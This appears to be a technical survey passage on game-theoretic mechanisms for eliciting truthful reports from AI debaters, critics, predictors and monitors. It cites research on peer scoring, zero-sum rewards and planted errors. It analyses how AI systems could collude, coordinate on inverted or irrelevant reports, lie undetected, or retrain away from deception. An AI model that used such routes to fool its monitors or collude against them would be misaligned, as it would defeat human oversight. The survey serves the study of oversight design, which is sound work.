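Informants may also have to decide what to investigate before they know what they will find. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's model, informants choose experiments simultaneously and at no cost, and everyone sees the results. An informant can add to what the decision-maker learns but can't take anything away.

If there are at least two informants and each can run an experiment that reveals everything, full disclosure is always an equilibrium. With two informants, Alice and Bob, Alice's choice makes no difference when Bob's experiment reveals everything, so she loses nothing by revealing everything too, and the same is true for Bob. This holds even if both would prefer the decision-maker to learn nothing, so the existence of a fully revealing equilibrium is weak evidence about how well competition works.

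Less informative equilibria can exist alongside the fully informative one. Suppose all informants have access to the same experiments, and any one of them can raise the total information to any higher level that is possible. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that an outcome is then an equilibrium exactly when no informant prefers a more informative one. For example, if Alice and Bob both prefer that the decision-maker learn nothing more, it is an equilibrium for neither to reveal anything more.

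These equilibria disappear when the informants' interests are opposed, meaning that their payoffs add up to a constant, and no two outcomes leave them all indifferent. If an equilibrium left out some information that an informant could reveal, revealing it would change at least one informant's payoff. Because the payoffs add up to a constant, a loss for one informant is a gain for another, so some informant would gain from revealing the information and could do so alone. Every equilibrium therefore reveals as much as possible.

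### Why the form of the reward matters

An apparently natural reward violates the condition about indifference. Suppose the judge ends with a probability m that the answer is "yes", and the protocol gives Alice a reward of m and Bob a reward of 1 − m. Before any experiment, the expected value of a Bayesian judge's final probability equals the judge's current probability. If the judge starts at 0.3, Alice's expected reward is 0.3 whether there is a perfect test or no test. Neither debater can gain by adding or dropping an experiment, so every outcome is an equilibrium, including one in which the judge learns nothing.

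An all-or-nothing verdict gives the debaters a reason to investigate. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, give the example of a trial in which the defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty and the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. A prosecutor acting alone would choose an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and does so three times in seven when the defendant is innocent. The judge would then put the probability of guilt at 50% in 60% of cases and convict, and would put it at zero in the rest and acquit. A defence lawyer acting alone would investigate nothing, and the judge would acquit everyone.

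When both lawyers can order any investigation, only certainty is stable:

- If the probability of guilt is at least 50% but below 100%, the judge will convict. The defence gains from a conclusive test, because it might clear the defendant.
- If the probability is above 0 but below 50%, the judge will acquit. The prosecutor gains from a conclusive test, because it might prove guilt.

The unique equilibrium outcome is therefore full revelation, and the judge convicts exactly the 30% who are guilty.

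This difference between rewards matters only when debaters choose what to investigate before they know the results. In the unravelling example, the seller's payoff is also proportional to the buyer's estimate, yet the seller reveals everything, because a seller who already knows the product is good expects to gain from proving it.

Gentzkow and Kamenica's companion paper requires a stronger form of this non-linearity when there are more than two possible states of the world. For any two states, an informant's payoff must not follow a straight line as the decision-maker's belief moves from certainty about one to certainty about the other. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, derive a similar condition for informants whose experiments are independent, and show that it is necessary and sufficient for every equilibrium to reveal the state. But Collina, Goel and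 colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, point out that in the standard model this condition can hold only if the decision-maker would take a different action in every state.

A yes-or-no verdict fails that requirement whenever there are more than two states. For example, the lawyers may have no reason to reveal which of two guilty defendants used the knife. But whenever the question of guilt remains open, one of the lawyers gains from settling it, so the verdict can still be right in every equilibrium of the trial, which is usually enough for debate.

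### When competition reveals less

The result weakens quickly if the lawyers share an interest in secrecy. In a variation of the trial, the only open question is whether the CIA obtained a terrorist's confession lawfully, and the judge convicts if it probably did. Any information about this also helps terrorist organisations prepare their members for interrogation, which both lawyers want to avoid. If they place weight c on this harm, with c between 4 and 25, the judge's final probability can be any value that is at most 1/2 − 1/√c or at least 1/2 + 1/√c.

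With c = 16, the judge's final probability may be 25% or 75%. If the initial probability is 30%, there is an equilibrium in which the judge ends at 25% nine times in ten and at 75% otherwise. The verdict is then wrong 25% of the time, compared with 30% if the judge heard nothing. Full revelation is also an equilibrium, but the lawyers like it less. Two AI debaters trained from the same model could plausibly share this preference, and a nominally zero-sum reward wouldn't remove it.

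Competition can also fail when each informant can investigate only its own case. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe two drug companies whose drugs each have a 20% chance of being highly effective. Half the customers always buy the drug that looks better, and the other half buy a drug only if it is more likely than not to be highly effective. The table shows the first company's share of all customers, and the second company's position is symmetric.

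| | Second company reveals nothing | Second company tests its drug |
|---|---|---|
| First company reveals nothing | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| First company tests its drug | 0.20 | 0.34 |

Each company does better by revealing nothing, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium gives customers no information. If the companies colluded, they would both test their drugs and sell more in total. If each could also test the other's drug, full revelation would again be an equilibrium. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) finds a milder version of this problem when informants disclose only the quality of their own proposals. They reveal more as their number grows, but they reveal everything only in the limit of infinitely many informants.

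Real debates also differ from the model in other ways. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that informants move simultaneously and don't randomise. When informants move in turn, each may stay quiet for fear that a helpful disclosure will prompt a rival to make a damaging one. The model also assumes that nobody can bury useful information under useless messages, but a debater can do this when the judge has limited time.

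People don't always behave as the theory predicts. *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (2021) describes a laboratory game in which one participant wanted a third to guess red and another wanted the third to guess blue. Theory predicted that the two competing informants would reveal everything. The paper reports that they revealed more than a single informant did, and the guesser earned more, but they still held some information back.

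### When lying has a price

In the case between hard evidence and cheap talk, informants can lie but face a penalty for it, such as the effort it takes or the credibility they lose. In Vaccari's model, two informants know a number θ and each reports a number to a decision-maker, who wants to approve a proposal if θ is at least 0 and reject it otherwise. A true report carries no penalty, and the penalty for a false one grows with its distance from θ.

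There is no babbling equilibrium here, because if the decision-maker ignored the reports, the informants would tell the truth to avoid the cost of lying, and the decision-maker would then want to listen.

But an equilibrium in which both informants always tell the truth is also impossible. Suppose Alice gains 1 from approval, Bob gains 1 from rejection, and an informant who lies loses the distance between the report and the truth. If both were always truthful, Alice would never report 0.1 while Bob reported −0.1. However the decision-maker would respond to those two reports, one informant could gain by lying. If the decision-maker would approve, Alice gains by reporting 0.1 when θ is −0.1, because she loses 0.2 by lying but gains 1 from approval. If the decision-maker would reject, Bob gains by reporting −0.1 when θ is 0.1.

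The decision-maker can still make the right choice every time, as in the following equilibrium:

- Bob always tells the truth.
- Alice reports 1 whenever θ is between 0 and 1, and otherwise tells the truth.
- The decision-maker approves only if Alice reports at least 1.

Alice would lose more by reaching 1 than she would gain from approval when θ is negative, but not when θ is 0 or more. Her exaggeration works as a costly signal, and Bob's true report lets the decision-maker learn the exact value of θ.

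The equilibrium's weak point is the decision-maker's odd response if Alice unexpectedly tells the truth. If θ is 0.4 and both informants report 0.4, the decision-maker must reject the proposal, even though Bob always tells the truth and his report shows that it deserves approval. Otherwise Alice could win approval with the truth and would stop paying to exaggerate. Vaccari proves that every equilibrium in which the decision-maker always chooses correctly depends on beliefs that support this kind of response. None of these equilibria survives if the decision-maker must, where possible, attribute surprising reports to a deviation by one informant rather than both.

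Vaccari then places two further restrictions on the decision-maker's beliefs and finds essentially one equilibrium that satisfies both. In extreme cases, where a successful lie would carry too large a penalty, both informants tell the truth. In closer cases they randomise between truth and exaggeration, and the decision-maker sometimes chooses wrongly. Penalties for lying can therefore rule out babbling without making the verdict reliable in close cases.

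### Many models, each with its own bias

Collina and colleagues drop the assumption that informants care only about winning. In their setup, a user consults several AI models, each with the objective of influencing what the user does. The providers first commit to how their models will converse, as they do when deploying a model with fixed weights. The user knows these policies and chooses the best response to them.

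The main assumption is that some weighted average of the models' goals comes close to the user's. Let u be the user's utility, which depends on the user's action and the state of the world, and let U₁, …, U_k be the utilities of the k models. There must be non-negative weights w₁, …, w_k that add up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and state

|w₁U₁ + … + w_kU_k + c − u| ≤ ε.

For example, a doctor might consult models from two drug companies. Each model's utility is the patient's benefit, plus a bonus b if the doctor prescribes its company's drug. If the doctor always prescribes one drug or the other, the average of the two utilities is the patient's benefit plus b/2. Subtracting the constant b/2 leaves the patient's benefit, which is what the doctor wants to maximize, so ε is 0 however large the bonus is.

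The first theorem concerns cases where a single well-aligned model could tell the user everything needed to choose the best action. Let u* be the user's expected utility from choosing that action every time. In every Nash equilibrium between the providers, the user's expected utility is at least u* − 2ε. The proof has three steps:

1. Imagine that one model switches to telling the user everything. The user then chooses the best action, and it doesn't matter which model switched.
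2. In equilibrium, no model gains by switching. The weighted average of the models' utilities is therefore at least as high in equilibrium as after a switch.
3. This average differs from the user's utility, apart from the constant c, by at most ε. It is at least u* − c − ε after a switch, and at most the user's equilibrium utility − c + ε in equilibrium. The user's equilibrium utility is therefore at least u* − 2ε.

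An equilibrium exists whenever at least two models are able to disclose everything, for the same reason as in Gentzkow and Kamenica's model.

The theorem is unusually strong because it covers every equilibrium, but it gives no useful guarantee when debaters only want to win. A debater arguing for "yes" gets the same payoff from a "yes" verdict whether the verdict is right or wrong. The same is true of any weighted average of the two debaters' payoffs. The user gets 1 from a correct verdict and 0 from a wrong one, so the average must differ from the user's payoff by at least 1/2 in one of these cases. With ε at 1/2 or more, the theorem guarantees the user no more than u* − 1, which is no guarantee. The theorem is useful only when the models care at least partly about the user's goals and their biases offset each other.

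Collina and colleagues also relax the requirement that an aligned model could identify the exact best action, requiring only that it could give the user a good estimate of each action's value. In exchange, the user must report its beliefs honestly and choose actions at random, favouring better actions more strongly as a parameter λ increases. With two actions, the user loses at most (ln 2)/λ from this randomness. If the estimates are off by at most ε, the guarantee also weakens by up to e^(4λε) − 1. Keeping each of these two losses below 0.05 requires λ of about 14 and estimates accurate to within 0.0009, so the bound is demanding in practice.

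A third result needs no assumption about how information is distributed. The user evaluates all the models and then uses only the one that gives the highest expected utility. If the condition on the average of the models' goals holds, competition to be chosen still brings the user close to the utility that a perfectly aligned model would provide.

To see whether that condition is realistic, the researchers had a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios and treated its ratings as a person's values. They created up to 100 imperfect copies by rewording the prompt. The best weighted average of the copies matched the original substantially better than any single copy. They found the same pattern with film ratings and people's answers to opinion polls. But rewording a prompt produces errors that partly cancel. If every provider's model has the same bias, such as a tendency to prolong users'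 time with it, no weighted average will remove it.

### When each informant knows only its own part

*Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) studies two sellers who each know only whether their own product is good or bad. The buyer gains 1 from buying a good product, loses 1 from buying a bad one, and gets 0 from buying nothing. Each seller commits to a policy for what to report and wants only to make the sale.

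Suppose first that the buyer simply makes the best choice given the reports, buys when indifferent between buying and not buying, and picks the first seller with probability p when two products look equally good. Both sellers reporting truthfully is then an equilibrium if and only if

p × P(both good) ≥ P(only the first is good), and
(1 − p) × P(both good) ≥ P(only the second is good).

With p = 1/2, this holds if both products are good with probability 0.49 and each is the only good one with probability 0.15, because 0.245 is more than 0.15. It fails if all four combinations are equally likely, because 0.125 is less than 0.25. In the second case, an honest seller makes a sale with probability 0.375, while a seller who always reports "good" against an honest rival makes a sale whenever the rival's product is bad, which happens with probability 0.5.

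The buyer can restore a truthful equilibrium by committing in advance to a different purchasing rule. For example, the buyer can buy from the first seller with probability p × P(both good) + P(only the first is good), calculated from the buyer's beliefs after the reports, and use the corresponding formula for the second. Truthful reporting is then an equilibrium for any initial probabilities, and it gives the buyer the highest possible payoff.

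But this rule has the same weakness as paying debaters in proportion to the judge's final probability. Each seller's chance of a sale is linear in the buyer's beliefs, so on average it doesn't depend on what anyone reports. Every pair of reporting policies is therefore an equilibrium, including one in which both sellers say nothing useful. When all four combinations are equally likely, the buyer's expected payoff is 0.75 if the sellers are truthful and 0 if they are uninformative. Teja and colleagues acknowledge that the buyer's payoff may differ between equilibria under their rules, and they prove that a good equilibrium exists without showing how to remove the bad ones.

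### Existence and uniqueness by assumption

| Main assumptions | Does an informative equilibrium exist? | Is every equilibrium informative? |
|---|---|---|
| Hard evidence, one informant who always wants a higher estimate, and a suspicious decision-maker | Yes, with full disclosure | Yes, if the decision-maker is sure that the informant has the evidence |
| Hard evidence and rivals, one of whom always wants the truth known | Yes, with full disclosure | Yes, and in the seller example even a naive decision-maker reaches the truth |
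| Rivals who can refute any false claim but no true one | Yes | Yes in the seller example, if the buyer sticks to the stated rule |
| Cheap talk about several dimensions, with biases along different lines | Yes, with full revelation | No, because babbling remains |
| Cheap talk, a yes-or-no verdict, and informants who care only about winning | No | No |
| Experiments chosen in advance, with the same ones open to every informant | Yes, if at least two informants can reveal everything | Yes, if payoffs add up to a constant and no two outcomes leave all informants indifferent |
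| Lies that cost more the larger they are | Yes, but not with both informants always truthful | Babbling is impossible, but the decision can be wrong |
| AI models whose average goals are within ε of the user's | Yes, if at least two models can disclose everything | The user gets within 2ε of the best possible result in every equilibrium, if one aligned model could identify the best action |
| Sellers who each know only their own quality | Yes for some initial probabilities, and for all of them if the buyer commits to a suitable rule | No under the linear rule, which also allows uninformative equilibria |

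## Reward rules that remove untruthful equilibria

The linear purchasing rule for two sellers has a truthful equilibrium, but it also has equilibria in which the buyer learns nothing. Economists call this partial implementation, because at least one equilibrium gives the desired outcome. Full implementation requires every equilibrium to give that outcome in every state of the world. In a debate, the state is the set of facts that settles the question, and the desired outcome is the correct verdict.

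### Why somebody's preferences must change

In the 1970s, the economist Eric Maskin found a condition that a goal must meet for any rules to fully implement it. Suppose a program is safe, and the agents' statements form an equilibrium that leads to the verdict "safe". Now suppose the program is unsafe and the agents make the same statements. If none would gain by saying something else, the statements are still an equilibrium, but the verdict is wrong.

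To rule this out, at least one agent's preferences must differ between the two states. Write f(θ) for the wanted outcome in state θ, and uᵢ for agent i's utility. Whenever f(θ) and f(θ′) differ, there must be an agent i and an outcome x such that

uᵢ(f(θ), θ) ≥ uᵢ(x, θ) and uᵢ(x, θ′) > uᵢ(f(θ), θ′).

Maskin monotonicity requires that, whenever a verdict is wrong, some agent prefers another outcome x to it, but would not prefer x if the verdict were right. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* (2025) calls this agent a "whistle-blower". The condition is necessary for a reward rule to rule out equilibria with wrong verdicts. With three or more agents, it is also sufficient, provided that the goal always selects an outcome that all the agents, or all but one, like best.

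Debaters who care only about winning can't be whistle-blowers. Alice wants a verdict in her favour whether she is right or wrong, and so does Bob. As *Direct Implementation with Evidence* (2021) points out, if preferences never vary, every pair of states that call for different outcomes violates Maskin's condition. No reward rule can then make the correct verdict the only equilibrium outcome, unless something besides the debaters' preferences changes with the truth. (The symmetry between true and false defeaters is one instance of this.)

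### Adding evidence and fines

Debaters may be able to prove different things depending on what is true. In *Implementation with partial provability*, Ben-Porath and Lipman (2012) study agents who all know the state and can support their claims with hard evidence. If the agents' preferences are the same in every state, full implementation requires that whenever two states call for different outcomes, some agent can prove something in one that it can't prove in the other. Ben-Porath and Lipman call this condition measurability and show that it is also sufficient, even with only two agents, if the designer can impose large enough fines.

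For example, suppose a judge wants to know whether a database contains a certain record. Alice can show the record if it is there, but nobody can prove that it is missing. Alice and Bob both know the truth, and the verdict is worth at most 1 to either of them.

1. Alice claims that the record exists or that it doesn't.
2. Bob accepts the claim or challenges it. If he accepts, the judge adopts the claim and the game ends.
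3. If Bob challenges, Alice can show the record or show nothing. The judge still adopts her original claim, but both debaters receive the payments below.

| | Alice claimed that the record exists | Alice claimed that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Alice shows the record | Alice −2, Bob −2 | Alice −2, Bob +2 |
| Alice shows nothing | Alice −2.1, Bob +2 | Alice −2.1, Bob −2 |

After a challenge, Alice saves 0.1 by showing the record, so she shows it if it exists. Bob therefore gains 2 by challenging a false claim and loses 2 by challenging a true one. Alice would lose at least 2 by lying and gain at most 1, so she tells the truth, Bob accepts, and neither is fined. This result holds even if Alice can forge a record, as long as forging it takes more than 0.1 off her reward, because showing it would save her only 0.1.

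This reasoning works backwards from the last move, so it shows that the truth is the only subgame-perfect outcome. An untruthful Nash equilibrium can still exist. Suppose the record exists, but Alice wants the judge to think it doesn't. She denies that it exists and plans to show nothing if Bob challenges her. Bob would then lose 2 by challenging, so he accepts, and neither can gain by changing plans. Alice's plan is irrational only because she would save 0.1 by abandoning it after a challenge, and if Bob never challenges, training would never correct it.

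The game also relies on each debater being sure of what the other knows. Ben-Porath and Lipman adapted it from an older game in which Alice reveals the truth by choosing between two options instead of showing evidence. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* reports that in such games, if the goal violates Maskin's condition, an arbitrarily small departure from common knowledge is enough to create equilibria with bad outcomes.

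*Implementation with Evidence* (Kartik and Tercieux, 2011) looks for rules that produce the desired outcome in every Nash equilibrium. It applies a version of Maskin's condition to agents' preferences over outcomes and evidence together, so it is enough if a piece of evidence becomes harder to produce when the state changes. This condition is weaker than Maskin's but still necessary. It is also sufficient with three or more agents, as long as at least two of them always prefer some other outcome to the current one. Small payments to the agents can ensure this.

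Under these conditions, the designer can implement any goal if at least one agent in each state even slightly dislikes reporting falsely. Suppose all the agents report that the program is safe when it isn't. The rules let an agent with this dislike correct its own report without changing the verdict. Because it prefers to do so, the false reports aren't an equilibrium.

The proof needs a third agent and an awkward rule: if reports conflict in certain ways, the agent who named the largest whole number gets the outcome it asked for. Such a conflict can't be an equilibrium, because an agent could always have named a larger number. A training process that reached such a conflict might produce ever larger numbers. Ben-Porath and Lipman use a similar rule in a second result, which covers Nash equilibria with three or more agents and arbitrarily small payments.

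### When agents score each other

If agents can't prove their claims, a designer might use peer scoring, which economists call peer prediction, to reward each agent for matching another agent's report. Suppose each question is equally likely to have the answer "yes" or "no", and two agents independently form impressions that are right 80% of the time. If both report truthfully, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If both always say "yes", they agree every time, so rewarding agreement favours always saying "yes" over reporting truthfully.

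In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) correct for this by subtracting the rate at which the agents would agree by chance. The designer estimates this rate by comparing one agent's report on one question with the other's on an unrelated question. Truthful agents agree on unrelated questions half the time, so each scores 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18. Agents who always say "yes" score 1 − 1 = 0.

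To see all the equilibria, let x be the probability that the first agent says "yes" when its impression is "yes", minus the probability that it says "yes" when its impression is "no". A truthful agent has x = 1, an agent who ignores its impression has x = 0, and an agent who always reports the opposite has x = −1. Define y in the same way for the second agent. Each agent's expected score is then

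0.18 × x × y.

The first agent does best with x = 1 if y is positive and x = −1 if y is negative. If y is 0, nothing the first agent does affects its score. There are therefore three kinds of equilibrium: both agents tell the truth, both invert their reports, or both ignore their impressions. Subtracting blind agreement makes the uninformative equilibrium less rewarding but does not remove it.

Inverted reports earn the same 0.18 as truthful ones. In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016), Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues call a rule strongly truthful if truthful reporting has a higher payoff than any strategy except relabellings of the answers, such as inversion. The exception reflects Maskin's problem again, because no agent's payoff depends on which answer is true. A rule in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) makes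 truth a best reply to anything the other agents do, but it still doesn't guarantee that truth does strictly better than relabellings.

*The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015) gives a reason not to worry much about inversion among people, who would have to coordinate on it for no gain. Two copies of one AI model might coordinate much more easily.

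Agents can do even better by agreeing on something irrelevant. Suppose half the answers they assess are long, and both agents say "yes" only to the long ones. They agree on every shared question and on half of the unrelated ones, so each scores 0.5, compared with 0.18 for truthful reporting. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that if a designer has only the agents' reports and doesn't know how their information is distributed, no scoring rule can guarantee that truthful reporting scores at least as high as every other equilibrium.

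### Checking some answers against the truth

Occasional checks give the agents a reason to care which answer is true. Suppose the designer compares a fraction c of the reports with trusted answers, paying 1 for a match and charging 1 for a mismatch, and uses peer scoring for the rest. The first agent's expected score becomes

x × [0.6c + 0.18(1 − c)y].

With c = 5%, two truthful agents each score 0.201 and two inverting agents each score 0.141, so the checks break the tie in favor of truth. But inverting is still an equilibrium, because an agent that switched to the truth would lose more on the peer-scored questions than it gained on the checked ones. The expression in brackets is positive for every y only if c is above 3/13 (about 23%), and truth is then the best strategy whatever the other agent does.

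The designer could instead drop peer scoring and give unchecked answers a flat score. The variable part of the score would be 0.6cx, which makes truth strictly best at any positive c. If the effort of forming an impression is equivalent to losing 0.03 from the agent's score, c has to be above 5%. More generally, for all the applicable peer scoring rules they know of, Gao and colleagues prove that basing rewards only on checked answers requires fewer checks than combining checks with peer scoring, even though it makes truth a dominant strategy.

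Gao and colleagues describe another design in which peer scoring helps, by de Alfaro and colleagues. It sorts student essay graders into a hierarchy. Teaching assistants check the students at the top, and each layer below is scored against its peers. If the top layer is truthful, the next layer's only best reply is to be truthful too, and so on down. Truthful grading is then the only equilibrium, even though the assistants check only the top layer. This requires every student to know which layer they are in.

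*Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) measures peer scoring by the fraction of answers a simple checking scheme would have to check against the truth to do equally well. A value of 1 means that peer scoring is as good as checking every answer, and 0 means that it is no better than paying at random.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer scoring to language models. A small "expert" model estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after seeing another model's answer. That other model's score is the increase in log probability. Qiu and colleagues used these scores to retrain an 8-billion-parameter model that had been made deceptive. An expert with 0.135 billion parameters was enough to recover most of the lost truthfulness. In separate tests, ordinary AI judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size,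 whereas peer scoring still worked when the models were more than 100 times larger than the expert.

The theorem shows that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher reward, but it doesn't show that honesty is the only equilibrium. The retraining used a fixed set of 120,000 pairs of answers, so it doesn't test whether models that kept adapting to one another's answers would find an irrelevant signal to agree on.

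### Which designs for AI systems give uniqueness

Bergemann and colleagues apply these ideas to AI systems with unknown goals and abilities. Their general theorems treat capability as hard evidence and identify which behaviour can arise in some equilibrium, so they concern partial implementation. Three of their constructions use AI systems to discipline one another, and two of these have a unique solution.

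The construction without a uniqueness result is a form of peer scoring. In one version of the example, two AI systems inspect a program that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Neither finds a flaw if the program is safe, and exactly one does if it is unsafe. Both systems want the developer to deploy the program, but the rewards cancel this preference, leaving only a multiple of the following score.

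| | Other system reports no flaw | Other system reports a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reports no flaw | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Reports a flaw | 1 | −1 |

Truthful reporting is an equilibrium because each system earns more by being truthful if the other is truthful. When a system finds no flaw, the probability that the other also found none is 2/3, so reporting no flaw earns an average of 5/9 and inventing one earns 1/3. When a system finds a flaw, the other has found none, so reporting the flaw earns 1 and hiding it earns 7/9.

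In another equilibrium, one system always reports a flaw and the other never does. The first earns 1 and would get only 7/9 by reporting no flaw, while the second earns 1/9 and would get −1 by reporting one. The developer then never deploys the program, which is the wrong decision half the time. The system that always reports a flaw earns more than it would in the truthful equilibrium, where it would average only 2/3.

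The second construction couples the rewards of two systems that both know the best action θ. Each system chooses its own action, and system i's preferred action is θ + bᵢ, where bᵢ is its bias. The designer doesn't know the biases but knows the downward-sloping curve they lie on. The rewards depend on the difference between the two actions.

In the simplest case, the biases are equal and opposite, and the designer penalises both systems for disagreeing. With biases of 1 and −1 and a penalty of 4.5 times the squared difference between their answers, the only Nash equilibrium is for the systems to choose θ + 0.1 and θ − 0.1, where θ is the truth. Each system errs slightly towards its own bias. The designer can bring both answers as close to θ as desired by raising the penalty.

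The result depends on the known curve. If both systems had a bias of 1, both would choose θ + 1 and incur no penalty because they agreed.

**A weak monitor.** In the third construction, the best action θ lies between 0 and 1, and a strong system prefers θ + b. A weaker monitor can't see θ but can see the bias b, perhaps by reading the strong system's reasoning. The monitor has its own bias w and prefers θ + w. If it could choose any reward for the strong system, it would cancel b − w instead of b, so that the strong system would choose θ + w.

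The designer therefore limits the monitor to a menu with one reward schedule for each possible value of b. Each schedule cancels the stated bias and also rewards two extreme actions, one far above 1 and one far below 0. If the monitor states b correctly, the strong system chooses θ. If the monitor understates b by δ, the strong system chooses the high extreme whenever θ is above 1 − δ.

Suppose w is 0.1 and the high extreme is 1.8. By understating b by 0.1, the monitor gets its preferred action 90% of the time, but the strong system chooses 1.8 the rest of the time. This raises the monitor's average squared error from 0.01 to about 0.056, so the monitor does better by being honest. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the honest schedule is the monitor's only best choice, and that choosing θ is then the strong system's only best action. The designer only needs to know a limit on the size of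 w.

The extreme actions that keep the monitor honest also make its mistakes more harmful. If it misreads b by 0.05, the strong system takes a very wrong action 5% of the time. Both uniqueness results rely on specific quadratic payoffs, so they do not establish the robust full implementation that Bergemann and colleagues leave to future work.

### Competing predictors

A designer can get a similar guarantee without knowing anyone's bias if later events reveal who was right. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) considers AI systems that predict the results of several possible actions, only one of which the decision-maker will take.

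Suppose a hospital wants the treatment with the best chance of recovery. Treatment A works for 50% of patients and treatment B for 25%. A single predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If the predictor is honest, the hospital chooses A and the expected score is −0.69. If it claims that A works for only 20%, the hospital chooses B, the worse treatment, and the expected score rises to −0.56 because B's results are easier to predict.

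Hudson uses at least two predictors and rewards each with its own score minus the average of the others' scores. This makes the game zero-sum, so a predictor gains no advantage by steering the hospital towards a predictable treatment, which would help its rivals equally. For each treatment, the hospital believes the most favourable prediction, and it then chooses the treatment that looks best.

- **Both predictors understate A.** If both say 20%, either can gain by saying 50%. The hospital switches to A, and the honest predictor scores −0.69 against its rival's −0.92.
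- **Both predictors overstate B.** If both say that B works for 60%, either can gain by saying 25%. The hospital still believes the rival and chooses B, and the honest predictor scores −0.56 against −0.81.

In every equilibrium, the hospital chooses A and both predictors report A's chances accurately. They may still misreport B's chances, as long as they don't make B look better than A. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum scoring can achieve this.

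A different decision rule makes complete honesty the only equilibrium. If the predictors disagree about any treatment, the hospital chooses a treatment they disagree about. But even slight noise in their predictions would make them disagree about every treatment, and the hospital's choice would have nothing to do with which treatment is better. A designer may therefore prefer the weaker guarantee, which degrades only slightly when predictions are slightly off.

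The theorems assume that all predictors have the same information. In a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained models whose predictions differed because of random variation, and these differences didn't lead to manipulation. The method still needs a result that somebody eventually observes, and many questions people would want to debate don't have one.

### When checking is costly

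So far, exposing a false claim has not reduced the critic's payoff. In practice, a critic may need computing time to check an answer, and the developer may reduce its payoff to account for that time. Suppose a proposer can be honest or lie, and a critic can check or not. Checking lowers the critic's payoff by 0.1 and always reveals a lie, and exposing a lie raises its payoff by 1. The proposer gains 1 from an undetected lie and loses 4 if the critic catches the lie. Each cell gives the proposer's payoff first.

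| | Critic checks | Critic doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer is honest | 0, −0.1 | 0, 0 |
| Proposer lies | −4, 0.9 | 1, 0 |

Honesty can't be an equilibrium here. If the proposer never lied, the critic would stop checking, and the proposer would start to lie. The only equilibrium is mixed: the proposer lies just often enough to make the critic indifferent between checking and not checking, and the critic checks just often enough to make the proposer indifferent between lying and telling the truth. If the proposer lies with probability q, the critic gains q − 0.1 on average from checking, so q must be 10%. If the critic checks with probability k, the proposer gains (1 − k) − 4k on average from lying, so k must be 20%. The critic therefore misses 80% of lies, and 8% of all answers are false and undetected.

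Punishing lies more severely increases the share of answers that are undetected lies. With a penalty of L, the critic checks with probability 1/(1 + L), while the lie rate stays at 10% because it depends only on the critic's payoffs. Raising the penalty from 4 to 9 halves the checking rate to 10% and raises undetected lies from 8% to 9% of answers.

The lie rate falls only if checking costs the critic less or rewards it more. If exposing a lie earned the critic 10 instead of 1, the proposer would lie 1% of the time. Making the payments zero-sum, apart from the cost of checking, also lowers the lie rate. The critic then loses 1 when it misses a lie and gains 4 when it catches one, so catching a lie is worth 5 more than missing it, and the lie rate falls to 0.1/5 = 2%. Under these payments, larger penalties reduce lying because the critic receives them, but the lie rate never reaches zero.

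### Planting errors

The designer can keep the critic checking by planting errors in some of the answers it sees. Suppose 12% of the answers contain planted errors, the critic can't tell which ones, and finding one earns it the usual 1. Checking then has an expected payoff of at least 0.12 − 0.1 = 0.02, even if the proposer never lies. The critic therefore always checks, so the proposer would lose 4 with any lie, and the proposer is honest in the only equilibrium.

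Planting too few errors reduces lying but doesn't eliminate it. If only 5% of the answers contain planted errors, the critic is indifferent when 10% of all the answers are wrong, so the proposer lies in about 5.3% of its own answers. With a larger reward for each planted error, fewer are needed. At a reward of 10, planting errors in more than 1% of the answers is enough.

Once planted errors guarantee that the critic checks, larger penalties become useful. If each check catches a lie with probability d and the penalty for a caught lie is L, lying is unprofitable when d is above 1/(1 + L). The critic needs to catch more than 20% of lies with a penalty of 4, but only more than 10% with a penalty of 9.

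The planted errors have to resemble the lies a proposer would tell. If they are easier to find, a critic can earn its reward with a quick search that would miss a carefully hidden lie. The designer must also have every answer checked, and must remove the planted errors before anyone relies on the results.

### What zero-sum rewards do about collusion

In the original checking game, the two sides could both gain by colluding. Each expects 0 in the mixed equilibrium, but an undetected lie adds 1 to their combined payoff. If they took turns as proposer and agreed never to check, each would average 0.5 per round. Peer scoring has the same weakness, since two agents who agree on an irrelevant signal both earn more.

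Zero-sum rewards remove the incentive for two debaters to collude, because whatever one gains, the other loses. This holds however many times they debate. With three or more debaters, two can still both gain by colluding against a third.

The protection weakens if the debaters also value something besides winning. Take the two-answer game with a judge who always sides with the truth when the debaters disagree. Suppose each debater also gains s whenever the judge accepts the false answer, perhaps because both want the judge to approve unsafe code. If both give the false answer, each gets s. A debater who switches to the truth wins 1 but gives up s, so collusion fails in a single debate whenever s is below 1.

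Repeated debates make collusion much easier. Suppose that after each debate the same pair meets again with probability δ, and that if either ever tells the truth, both will be honest from then on. A debater who keeps colluding expects a total of s/(1 − δ), and one who breaks the arrangement gets 1. Collusion is therefore an equilibrium whenever

s ≥ 1 − δ.

If s is only 0.05, the debaters can sustain the lie when δ is at least 95%, which means an average of at least 20 debates. A payoff gap that is large enough for one debate may therefore be far too small for a long series.

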